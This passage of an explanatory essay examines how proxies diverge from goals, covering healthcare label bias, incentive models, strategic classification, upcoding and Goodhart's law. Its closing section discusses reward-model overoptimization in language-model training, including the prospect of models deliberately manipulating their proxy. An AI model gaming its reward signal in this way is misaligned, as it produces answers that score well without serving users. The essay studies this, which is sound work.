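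The notation Y = G + b(x) + e shows why the error in the label is hard to detect. If the error b is more negative for one group, a model that predicts the label Y correctly will underestimate that group's need G. Engineers who suspect bias often check whether the training data has too few Black patients or whether race is among the inputs. Neither check would have helped here, because a larger sample would have carried the same error, and other inputs, such as last year's costs, already reflected differences in access to care. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, point out that the data used to evaluate a model can have the same fault as the data used to build it.

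Obermeyer and colleagues list similar cases elsewhere. Police data record more crime where officers look harder for it, and readmission rates make hospitals that serve poor patients look worse.

If nobody can obtain a better label, it sometimes helps to give the model less information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove a result about when this works. As before, Y is the label and G the goal. Let X be the inputs already in the model and Z a candidate for inclusion. Suppose that, among cases with the same X, Z tends to rise with the label but is unrelated to the goal or falls with it:

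Cov(Z, Y | X) > 0 and Cov(Z, G | X) ≤ 0, on average over X.

If the model's prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out reduces the average squared error in predicting G, even though it makes the predictions of Y worse. In the main example, Y is arrests, G is crime and Z is neighbourhood. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, yet is more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrests and may worsen its predictions of crime.

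They then tested the idea on an artificial version of the 2019 data, which the original researchers had released to protect patients' privacy. Two models predicted future cost. One used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients. The smaller model dropped past spending, age, sex and race together, so the experiment does not show which omission mattered most. The theorem is also hard to apply, because the sign of the relationship between Z and the goal is usually unknown when nobody has measured the goal.

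### High risk and likely benefit

A perfect measure of illness would still leave a gap between predicting need and running a useful programme. Health systems assume that the sickest patients will gain most from care management. Obermeyer and colleagues state this assumption openly, and their label experiment does not test it. If V is the number of emergency visits and hospital stays a patient will have, then for a patient with characteristics x

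risk(x) = E[V | x, no programme]

benefit(x) = E[V | x, no programme] − E[V | x, programme].

How much a patient benefits from a programme depends on both their risk and how far the programme would reduce it. Suppose it would cut patient A's visits from four to 3.9 and patient B's from two to one. A ranking by risk puts A first, although the programme would prevent ten times as many visits for B. Sheth and colleagues give the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator, whose future costs are enormous but who has little use for a care coordinator. Somebody who has just started insulin, or whose pharmacy has refused a prescription over an insurance problem, may need only a few phone calls to stay out of hospital.

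Benefit is much harder to predict, because nobody sees the same patient both with and without the programme. Trials of care management have also given mixed results. A randomised trial in Camden, New Jersey, enrolled people who already had very high costs and found no significant reduction in readmissions. Another in Contra Costa County, California, enrolled people at risk of worsening health, and it reduced avoidable admissions. Patel, Pollack and Basu (2025), in *Preventing Tomorrow's High-Cost Claims*, think the choice of patients explains the difference. They may be right, but the programmes also differed in what they offered and where.

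Patel and colleagues also tracked expensive patients over time, using records of 13.1 million Medicaid members in 15 states. They found 83,386 people who had each cost at least $25,000 in the first half of 2019. In the second half, monthly spending on this group fell by 41.6%, from $394.9 million to $230.8 million, and 54% of its members dropped below the threshold.

Much of this is regression to the mean. People cross a high threshold partly because of lasting illness and partly because they had an unusually bad few months, and the bad months tend to end. If spending has the same average m and the same spread in both periods, with a correlation of r between them, a simple linear forecast for someone who spent c is

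m + r(c − m).

With m = $3,000 and r = 0.5, a patient who cost $40,000 in one half-year would be expected to cost $21,500 in the next. A programme that enrolled such patients in July could report a large saving by December without having helped anyone. Trials like Camden's avoid this mistake because they compare enrolled patients with a control group, whose spending also falls.

The finding is a good argument against choosing patients by past cost. It applies less to the algorithm in the 2019 study, which forecast future cost and would have learned from its training data that very high costs tend to fall. Patel and colleagues recommend reaching "rising-risk" patients earlier, and half of the people above the threshold in the second half of 2019 came from a group that a model had flagged as rising-risk. But that group had 1.78 million members, and only about 2% of them crossed the threshold,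 while 46% of people who had already been above it stayed there. Patel and Basu have financial ties to Waymark, which provides care management to Medicaid members and is paid out of the savings.

### The Washington comparison

Sheth and colleagues compared the two kinds of ranking at Medicaid clinics in Washington State where Waymark provided care management. From May to August 2024, all the clinics ranked patients by predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. In September, one group switched to ranking by predicted benefit, and the rest continued to rank by risk. The study followed 9,266 patients until December, all from the 30% at highest predicted risk. The staff who contacted patients did not know which method had produced their ranked lists.

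To predict benefit, the researchers used a causal forest, which repeatedly splits patients into groups to find those in which outcomes with and without the programme differ most. They trained it on earlier patients who had or had not taken part. When they ranked the same patients by risk and by predicted benefit, only 20.4% of the top third overlapped. Ranking by risk favoured people with several chronic conditions and many past hospital visits, while ranking by benefit favoured those with newer diagnoses, fewer illnesses, missed medication, refused prescriptions or a recent problem such as losing reliable access to food.

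The clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 member-months than the 187.5 the researchers would have expected without the switch. Spending fell by an estimated $123 per member per month. Visits fell among Black, Hispanic and White patients, although the estimated drop for Black patients was the smallest and had a wide margin of error.

There are reasons to doubt that reordering a list could by itself halve emergency and hospital use. Only about 31% of the patients took part in the programme. Among those who did, the estimated reduction was 208.4 visits per 1,000 member-months, which would lower the average for all patients by about 64, less than the estimated 92. The margins of error are wide enough for chance to explain the difference, but the clinics that switched may also have improved in some other way.

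Clinic and company managers chose which clinics would switch, partly based on which were ready. The researchers adjusted for differences between the patients and for earlier trends, and found no similar change among lower-risk patients who were not eligible for outreach. But they calculated that an unmeasured factor could explain the whole result if it was associated with both the switch and the outcome by a fairly small ratio of 1.5. All but one of the authors work for Waymark, which may profit from the method. A randomised trial run by someone else would be much more convincing.

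The study also complicates the remedy suggested by the 2019 experiment. A model trained to count chronic conditions would favour many of the patients whom the benefit ranking moved down the list, so a hospital may have to choose between helping the sickest patients and helping those it can help most. Predicting benefit doesn't remove the problem of the label either. The Washington model measured benefit as hospital and emergency visits avoided, and considered only patients likely to have such visits. A sick person who can't easily get to a hospital has few visits to avoid, so she could still rank near the bottom.

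## Moral hazard: who acts on the metric and who bears the cost

The cost forecast measured patients' needs inaccurately even though nobody was trying to exploit it. Other failures begin when people learn that a number affects them, or that they can profit from it. Economists describe these situations in terms of a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who has to put in effort to do it. The principal can't see how the agent divides his effort, so she pays him according to a measure. School boards and teachers have this relationship, as do governments and private insurers.

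### Paying for one task out of several

In the simplest principal-agent model, the agent has one task. A stronger incentive gets more of it done but exposes him to more risk, because the measure depends partly on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks. They wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output. Their first example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills that tests cover. Both could be right, because a bonus affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

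A simple version of the model shows how much this can cost. Suppose the agent chooses an amount of effort for each task, written as a list a = (a₁, a₂, ...). One unit of effort on task i adds fᵢ to the value the principal receives and gᵢ to the measure. Adding up over the tasks gives

value = f·a

measure = g·a

cost of effort = ½|a|²

where |a|² is the sum of the squared efforts, so each extra hour on a task is harder than the last. The principal pays a salary plus a bonus of β for every unit of the measure.

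The agent chooses a to make βg·a − ½|a|² as large as possible. The last unit of effort on task i earns him βgᵢ and costs him aᵢ, so he stops where the two are equal:

a = βg.

The bonus determines how hard he works, but only the measure determines how he divides the work. Since the bonus merely moves money from one party to the other, their combined gain is the value minus the cost of effort:

f·a − ½|a|² = β(f·g) − ½β²|g|².

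This is largest when

β = f·g / |g|²

and the gain is then (f·g)² / (2|g|²). If the principal could see the agent's effort and pay for it directly, she would choose a = f, for a gain of ½|f|². Dividing the first gain by the second gives

(f·g)² / (|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ

where θ is the angle between f and g if they are drawn as arrows.

Suppose basic skills and reasoning are equally valuable, but the test covers only basic skills. Then f = (1,1) and g = (1,0). The best bonus is β = 1, and the teacher puts one unit of effort into basic skills and none into reasoning. The value is 1 and the effort costs ½, for a gain of ½. Paying for both tasks directly would have produced a value of 2 at a cost of 1, so half the possible gain is lost. Raising the bonus to β = 2 doubles test scores, but the effort then costs as much as it is worth and the gain falls to zero. An administrator who looked only at the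 scores would think the larger bonus had worked.

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes measures by two properties, distortion and risk. The cosine captures distortion. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, credits it to Baker and shows how risk enters. If the agent dislikes risk to a degree r, and luck adds noise with variance σ² to the measure, the gain shrinks further, by the factor

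1 / (1 + rσ²/|g|²).

A more precise test brings this factor closer to 1 but leaves cos²θ unchanged, much as extra data reduced the noise in a label but not its systematic error. Baker (1992) had already shown in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* that a measure other than the principal's objective will generally give imperfect incentives even if the agent is risk-neutral.

A strong correlation in past data does not show that the angle is small. Suppose salaried teachers have always split their time evenly between the two tasks, and some work longer than others. Test scores will then track the total value of their teaching perfectly. But once the board pays for test scores, teachers have a reason to stop splitting their time evenly, and the correlation disappears.

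The cosine formula also assumes that the tasks are equally demanding and don't affect each other. Budde gives an example in which only one of two tasks has value, the measure counts both equally, and work on either makes the other easier. The formula gives half the possible gain, but the true figure, before any loss from risk, is three quarters. The efforts people end up choosing matter more than how closely the measure resembles the goal.

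### When a weak bonus, or none, is best

In the model so far, a teacher without a bonus does nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the more plausible assumption that people will do a certain amount of work for a salary and don't mind how they divide it between tasks. Suppose a builder will happily work eight hours a day for a fixed wage, and the value of the job is the hours he spends on careful workmanship multiplied by the hours he spends keeping to the schedule. The homeowner can ask for four hours of each, which gives a value of 4 × 4 = 16. If she adds even a tiny bonus for finishing on time, the builder spends the whole day on the schedule, and the value falls to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage beats every bonus when the unmeasured task is essential and the worker can shift his time freely between tasks.

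Holmstrom and Milgrom think home-remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion because builders might sacrifice quality to meet a deadline. Contracts for commercial buildings often do reward it, and there the risk is lower because commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would void a deadline clause.

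A complete switch of attention is an extreme case. More generally, if the test measures basic skills without noise and nobody can measure reasoning, the best bonus for basic skills is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is the value of a little more teaching of basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more teaching of reasoning. C₁₂ is how much an extra unit of effort on basic skills adds to the cost of further effort on reasoning, and C₂₂ is how quickly that cost rises with effort on reasoning. If the two tasks compete for the teacher's time, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller than B₁, possibly zero. If better basic skills make reasoning easier to teach, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger than B₁. Resolving the dispute over test-based pay therefore depends partly on finding out which case holds in classrooms, which can't be deduced from the theory.

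Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support for the model in the fast-food industry. Franchise owners kept at least 90% of their restaurant's sales revenue, while managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus. An owner benefits from looking after the building and the customers, so a strong reward for sales is less likely to make the owner neglect them. The pattern fits the model, although owners and employed managers may differ in other ways.

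### Classifiers that people try to pass

Many automated systems accept or reject people instead of paying them a bonus. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. A school could choose pupils by the number of books in their homes, but parents who knew this could fill the attic with books nobody reads.

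They describe the problem as a game. The school publishes a rule f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A family with features x then presents features y, chosen to maximise

f(y) − c(x, y)

where c is the cost of changing x into y. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected family will change its features whenever the cheapest way to get accepted costs less than 2. The school wants its decisions to be correct for the families' original features.

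Suppose each book costs 0.04 and the school wants families that originally owned at least 100. If it sets the threshold at 100, every family with 51 to 99 will buy enough to get in. If it sets the threshold at 149, a family with 100 books will buy the other 49 for 1.96, but a family with 99 would have to pay 2.00 and won't. The school then admits exactly the families it wanted, but a qualified family with 100 books has to buy 49 useless ones. The school's payoff depends only on correct decisions, so it has no reason to care about this expense.

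Hardt and colleagues show that a program can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple form, such as when going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. For general costs, finding even a good approximation is computationally intractable. They also tested their method on real spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, though they had to model what it would cost spammers to change the reviews. The method beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong.

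Even if the rule is kept secret, people can often work it out by watching who gets accepted. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

A more basic objection is that the game treats every response as gaming. Podimata's survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) separates features that cause the outcome from those that only accompany it. Opening more credit cards may raise a credit score without making anyone more likely to repay a loan, but studying for an entrance exam can make someone a better student. Podimata also notes that most of this research assumes people know the rule and respond perfectly, which is rarely true. Where people misunderstand a rule, the models may overstate how much gaming it will cause, or miss the useless things people do because they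 guessed the rule wrong.

### When a score rewards improvement

Kleinberg and Raghavan ask when an evaluator can get people to improve instead of gaming the score. Their main example is a teacher who can see only exam and homework marks. Studying raises both marks, cheating in the exam raises only the exam mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark.

Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both a student's exam mark and homework mark, an hour of cheating on the exam adds 3 to the exam mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark. If only the exam counts, cheating on it is the better use of an hour. If both marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the average, and an hour of either kind of cheating adds 1.5. Studying raises the average most as long as the exam has between one third and two thirds of the weight.

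The general condition concerns how much time a student would need to replace an hour of studying. To get the same marks dishonestly, he would need 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying, or 80 minutes in all, so the teacher can find weights that make studying worthwhile. If each kind of cheating added 5 points an hour instead of 3, he would need only 2/5 + 2/5 = 4/5 of an hour, or 48 minutes. He could then match any amount of studying and have time left to raise his marks further. No choice of weights would get him to study, and neither would any more complicated formula that rewards higher marks. In symbols, the teacher can induce studying if and only if

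(study's effect on exam / cheating's effect on exam) + (study's effect on homework / copying's effect on homework) ≥ 1.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a version of this for any number of tasks and measures. If some mix of other activities produces at least the same marks in less time, nobody who responds perfectly will choose the desired activity. Otherwise, a simple weighted sum of the measures is enough to induce it. The result helps explain why a second measure can be useful even when people can game it, and shows that another measure won't help if gaming takes little enough time. But an evaluator can use this condition only by knowing how productive each kind of cheating is, which people have good reason to hide.

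People can respond to a score in ways that are honest but harmful. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks on a tool that assesses the risk of child neglect partly from a family's past use of public services. Parents who fear a high score might stop applying for food stamps or public housing, which would lower the score but leave the child worse off.

### Predictions that change the outcome

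A prediction can also change the outcome without anyone gaming it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that thinks an applicant may default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative and show that strategic classification is a special case.

When people act on a model's predictions, the cases that arise depend on the model, whereas in ordinary machine learning they stay the same whatever the model. There are then two different goals, stability and optimality. A model is stable if it has the lowest error of any model on the cases it produces, so retraining it on those cases would change nothing. A model is optimal if its error on the cases it produces is lower than any other model's error on the cases that other model would produce.

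An example of theirs, with a loan and some invented numbers put in, shows the difference. Suppose there are equal numbers of risky and safe borrowers, and that the bank's model gives risky ones a chance of default of ½ + θ and safe ones ½ − θ. If the bank treated everyone alike, 60% of the risky group would default. But higher scores bring higher interest rates, so the actual figure for the risky group is

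0.6 + 0.25θ

and the figure for the safe group is 0.4 − 0.25θ.

A model trained on the old data predicts that 60% of the risky group will default. The bank raises the group's interest rates, and 62.5% default. It retrains the model, raises rates again, and 63.1% default. With repeated retraining, the predicted and recorded default rates converge on 63.3%. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but a calibration check cannot show that the bank's own interest rates caused some of the defaults it predicts.

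The optimal model is worse for these borrowers. It has θ = 0.2, so it predicts a 70% chance of default for the risky group, of whom 65% default. Its predictions are wrong by five points, but its average squared error is lower (0.230 against 0.232) because it pushes people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. A bank that judged its models only by accuracy after deployment would favour the one that causes more defaults among risky borrowers. A real bank would also lose money on the defaults, which might discourage it from using that model.

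Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the measure of error is well behaved and the cases are not too sensitive to changes in the model. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. Even if it does, the resulting model may not be good for the people it scores.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

In the 2000s, the English health service set hospitals targets for waiting times and punished those that missed them. Bevan and Hood studied the results in 2006, and Thomas and Uminsky summarise their findings. Bevan and Hood began with three kinds of gaming known from Soviet factories:

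- **Ratchet effects:** a wise factory director exceeds his plan by 5% but never by 25%, since a very good year would mean a harder target next time.
- **Threshold effects:** performance bunches around the target, because doing better than the target earns nothing.
- **Output distortions:** managers reach the target by sacrificing things that nobody measures.

The examples from emergency departments are mainly output distortions. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency room. Others kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. The multitask model predicts this behaviour when a bonus covers only one task. These tactics improved the figures but left people worse off, including patients waiting for surgery elsewhere in the same hospital. The linear model would not predict threshold effects, because it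 pays the same for every improvement. A four-hour limit gives a hospital no reason to shorten a wait from three hours to one, and little reason to hurry once a patient has waited five.

Hospitals reported that they saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed by researchers said they had been seen in that time. Some of the 21-point gap may come from faulty memories or different ideas about when a wait begins, so it does not measure how much the hospitals cheated. The target may still have shortened waits overall, even if the official figures exaggerated the improvement.

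### Diagnosis codes in Medicare Advantage

Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, also pays private insurers to cover those who prefer a private plan. Under this arrangement, called Medicare Advantage, an insurer receives a fixed amount for each member, adjusted by a risk score that Medicare calculates largely from the diagnoses doctors recorded the year before. Without the adjustment, insurers would try to avoid sick people. But the adjustment also means that an insurer earns more when its members have more diagnoses on record, and taxpayers bear most of the cost.

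Most payments to doctors in traditional Medicare do not depend on diagnoses, unlike payments to private plans. The economists Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton used this difference in *Upcoding* (2020). They examined how average risk scores changed in places where private plans gained or lost market share, and estimated that the same person has a score 6% to 16% higher in a private plan than in traditional Medicare. Comparing whole markets avoids mistaking a difference in members' health for a difference in coding. In March 2025, the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated that Medicare would pay private plans $84 billion more that year than traditional Medicare would have spent on the same people. It attributed about $40 billion of this to coding, even after a 5.9% cut that Medicare applies to all the plans' scores.

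Insurers reply that they look harder for illness and that traditional Medicare misses much of it. The stroke records gave good reason to think that many real illnesses go unrecorded, so some of the extra diagnoses are probably correct. But the payments can still be too high, because Medicare sets the price of each diagnosis using patients in traditional Medicare, where doctors have less reason to record mild cases. An insurer that records every mild case as well is paid a price based on sicker people, even if every code is true.

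Software that searches medical charts for missing diagnoses makes it easier to record more of them. In the multitask model, it raises the effect of coding effort on the measure (g) without changing how much that effort helps patients (f). The best response would be to pay less per diagnosis, unless doctors use the extra diagnoses to treat patients.

### When the party running the system gains from its errors

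An organisation that builds or buys a system also chooses the label it predicts and decides how to use the predictions. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) study regulation when some of the firms using algorithms want to discriminate. They conclude that a regulator should let firms use any input that helps prediction, but require them to disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule. Under the model's assumptions, the regulator can then force biased and unbiased firms with the same prediction function to make the same decisions, which is harder to do when people make the decisions.

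Rambachan and colleagues' argument assumes that the firm and society agree on which outcome to predict. They acknowledge that this assumption often fails, and cite the algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their health. Disclosure would still show a regulator which outcome a firm had chosen, but someone would have to decide whether the choice was acceptable. Insurance is a hard case because refusing to pay for care saves the insurer money whether or not the patient needed it.

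In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over a program called nH Predict. It estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary. They also allege that patients won more than 90% of their appeals, and that the company relied on very few people appealing. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. It says nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that its decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

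Even if the 90% figure is right, it is not the program's error rate, because the patients who appeal are probably those with the strongest cases. This is the same problem of selective labels that affected the heart test results. Most of the other refusals might have been justified. But a low rate of appeals would let an insurer keep the savings from many wrongful refusals, since a sick person may die or pay for the care herself before an appeal succeeds. Federal guidance issued in 2024 allows private Medicare plans to use algorithms if they base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. This safeguard depends on how independently the staff judge each case, and reviewers sometimes defer to a machine.

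In January 2026 the government began a pilot with a similar incentive, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). In six states, technology companies use AI and other tools to review certain treatments in traditional Medicare, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. The companies receive a share of the spending they prevent.

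The multitask model shows the danger of such a payment. Suppose a company can put effort into refusing useless treatments or useful ones. Refusing a useless treatment saves 1, refusing a useful one causes a net harm of 1, and both reduce spending equally, so f = (1, −1) and g = (1, 1). Then f·g = 0, so the best bonus is zero. Real companies may find useless treatments much easier to refuse, and the model leaves out any wish to do the job well, but a payment based only on averted spending gives them no financial reason to tell the two apart.

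The agency that runs Medicare defends the pilot by saying that it covers services with a history of waste and fraud, some of which can harm patients. The heart-attack study found enough useless testing to make such waste believable. As safeguards, the pilot excludes emergency care, requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse payment, and lets doctors resubmit a request as often as they like. The agency also adjusts the companies' pay for the quality of their work and can penalise them for improper refusals. In the model, a penalty lowers the second number in g. If a wrongful refusal cost a company as much as it saved, g would become (1, 0) and the best bonus would rise from 0 to 1. This would require the agency to find the wrongful refusals, including those that neither the patient nor the doctor contests.

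## Why a good proxy can fail when it is maximised

A proxy can also fail when nobody has a reason to game it. In the notation Y = G + b(x) + e, the noise e averages to zero across all cases. But a system that maximises the proxy selects the cases with the highest scores, and those scores are high partly because e happened to be positive.

### Choosing the best of a thousand

Suppose one program writes 1,000 answers to a question and another program scores them. Let V be the true quality of an answer, which is the goal, and let E be the error in its score. The score, which is the proxy, is

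U = V + E.

Suppose also that V and E are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and quality is then 1/√2, or about 0.71.

The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the top score averages about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Quality and error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of the top score. The winning answer therefore has an expected quality of about 2.3, compared with 3.2 if somebody could choose by quality directly.

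Large values of a normal variable are so rare that two fairly large ones together are more likely than a single huge one. The probability density of quality V and error E is proportional to e^(−(V² + E²)/2), so a score of 4.6 is about 200 times as likely to consist of 2.3 of quality and 2.3 of error as of error alone.

Choosing by score still works well here. The winner is better than about 99% of the answers, but it is only half as good as someone taking its score at face value would expect.

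Now suppose that E instead follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled so that its standard deviation is still 1, and that nothing else changes. Most errors are now slightly smaller, but there are more very large ones. An error above 10 occurs about once in 5,000 answers, whereas a normally distributed error that large would practically never occur. The correlation between score and quality is still 0.71.

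| Number of answers | Expected quality of the winner, normal error | Expected quality of the winner, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the highest-scoring of a million answers has an expected score of about 80. No answer has a quality near 80, so almost all of that score is error, and the chosen answer is barely better than one picked at random. With only ten answers to choose from, the chosen answer is equally good under either kind of error. A correlation measured on ordinary answers would not show which kind of error the proxy has.

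### The conditions behind the table

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of the results in both columns. It assumes that quality and error are independent, and examines how the average quality of answers scoring at least t changes as t grows.

For the heavy-tailed case, they require the error to be "subexponential". Roughly, this means that when two errors add up to something enormous, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it. Quality must have a finite average and a much thinner tail than the error. In symbols, for some p > 1,

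tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(E > t) → 0.

The average quality of the selected answers then falls back to the average of all answers, so extreme selection achieves nothing.

For the thin-tailed case, the requirement is

P(E > t + 1) / P(E > t) → 0,

which means that each further step up in error becomes ever harder to reach. Normal errors meet this condition, but exponential ones do not, because their ratio stays constant. If quality also has a finite average and no upper limit, the average quality of the selected answers grows without bound.

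El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. In the table, going from 100 answers to 1,000 is harmful because it lowers expected quality from 1.3 to 0.6. But expected quality cannot fall below the overall average while the error is independent of quality, because a better answer always has a better chance of being selected. For maximisation to leave people worse off than no selection at all, raising the score usually has to reduce something they value.

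### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a proxy can diverge from a goal, and selecting lucky errors is only one of them. Two of the four are easy to see in basketball, an example used in *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023).

- Regressional: choosing high values of an imperfect proxy also chooses its errors. Taller people are better at basketball on average, but the best few players among the very tall are unlikely to be the tallest.
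- Extremal: the proxy reaches values at which its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. Very tall people tend to be less well coordinated than moderately tall ones, so a coach who kept looking for more height could end up with worse players.
- Causal: acting on the proxy changes what connects it to the goal. A planner who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills may build so many in one area that they slow the wind.
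- Adversarial: people with other aims respond to the metric. If a teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more and starts giving marks for questions, pupils may ask pointless ones.

These forms often occur together, but they need different responses. *Embedded Agency* (2019) presents the regressional form as the easiest to handle, because Bayes' rule gives the right correction. In the example with normal errors, this means halving every score. Halving doesn't change which answer scores highest, but it gives a realistic estimate of how good that answer is. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because it involves extrapolation, and records of players of ordinary height contain little information about players who are nine feet tall.

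The blog post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and that Goodhart's original law does not seem to be about the regressional form. The second objection is historically fair, since Goodhart was describing what happens when central banks act on a relationship, not the selection of noise. But the regressional form still matters in practice because it affects any selection by an imperfect measure.

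### Leaving something out of the objective

A proxy often measures some of what people want quite accurately and ignores the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case with a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. In one example, the designers of a recommender system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, but users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100.

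Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The total is 16, and the limit is fully used, since 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100. The designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement quality, because these are easier to measure. If it raises the two equally and takes from the other two equally, the results are:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total value |
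|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is an excellent guide for about the first two thirds of its rise, from 2 to 10, because every increase also raises the total. Over the last four points, the proxy keeps improving but the total falls below where it started. This resembles the teacher who drops reasoning when only basic skills earn a bonus, except that here the problem arises without anyone having to pay the system or distrust it.

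Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general theorem is stronger. Under certain conditions, maximising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually makes the person worse off by as much as one likes. The main assumptions are:

- More of any attribute is always better for the person and always uses up some of a limited resource.
- The proxy always increases with each attribute it includes, and the robot pushes it as high as it can go.
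- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do severe damage.
- The set of feasible states that reach any given level of value is closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad.

If well-being and diversity cannot drop below zero in the recommender example, the third assumption fails and the loss stops at 14.1. The first assumption can also fail, since better conversations might improve a community's well-being instead of competing with it, much as better basic skills might make reasoning easier to teach. The theorem therefore identifies conditions under which an incomplete objective is ruinous, but whether a real system meets them is an empirical question.

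They also prove that improving the proxy helps under certain conditions. An attribute's sensitivity is the value of a little more of it, divided by the amount of the resource needed to produce that increase. If the proxy consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivities, values them as the person does, and the robot does not waste resources, then small improvements in the proxy also improve the total. In the example, revenue starts with seven times the sensitivity of well-being (1/2 against 1/14), and the two are equal when every attribute reaches 5. After that point, the designers need to change the proxy or stop.

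### Reward models

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, maximise a proxy deliberately. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose which of two answers they prefer. The developers train a reward model to predict these preferences, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's score is the proxy, and the goal is an answer people would really prefer.

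To limit the damage from errors in the reward model, developers usually penalise the language model for moving far from its original behaviour. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) is the new probability of an answer x and Q(x) is the original one. Choosing the best of N answers corresponds to a KL divergence of about log N − (N − 1)/N, or 5.9 for a thousand answers.

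The classic experiment is Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every answer would have been expensive, so they used one reward model as a stand-in for people, the "gold" model, and trained others to imitate its preferences. As they optimised against the imitations, the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

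R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The whole gain disappears at d = e^(α/β), which is about 2.7 times as far. Gao and colleagues also explain how a reward model might learn to favour length: if informative answers tend to be longer, training for a high score may produce longer answers that are no better. They warned that the curves might break down once models became capable of manipulating the proxy on purpose.

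The problem can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons. With GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard, the same formula fitted well, and the decline remained after correcting for the length of answers.

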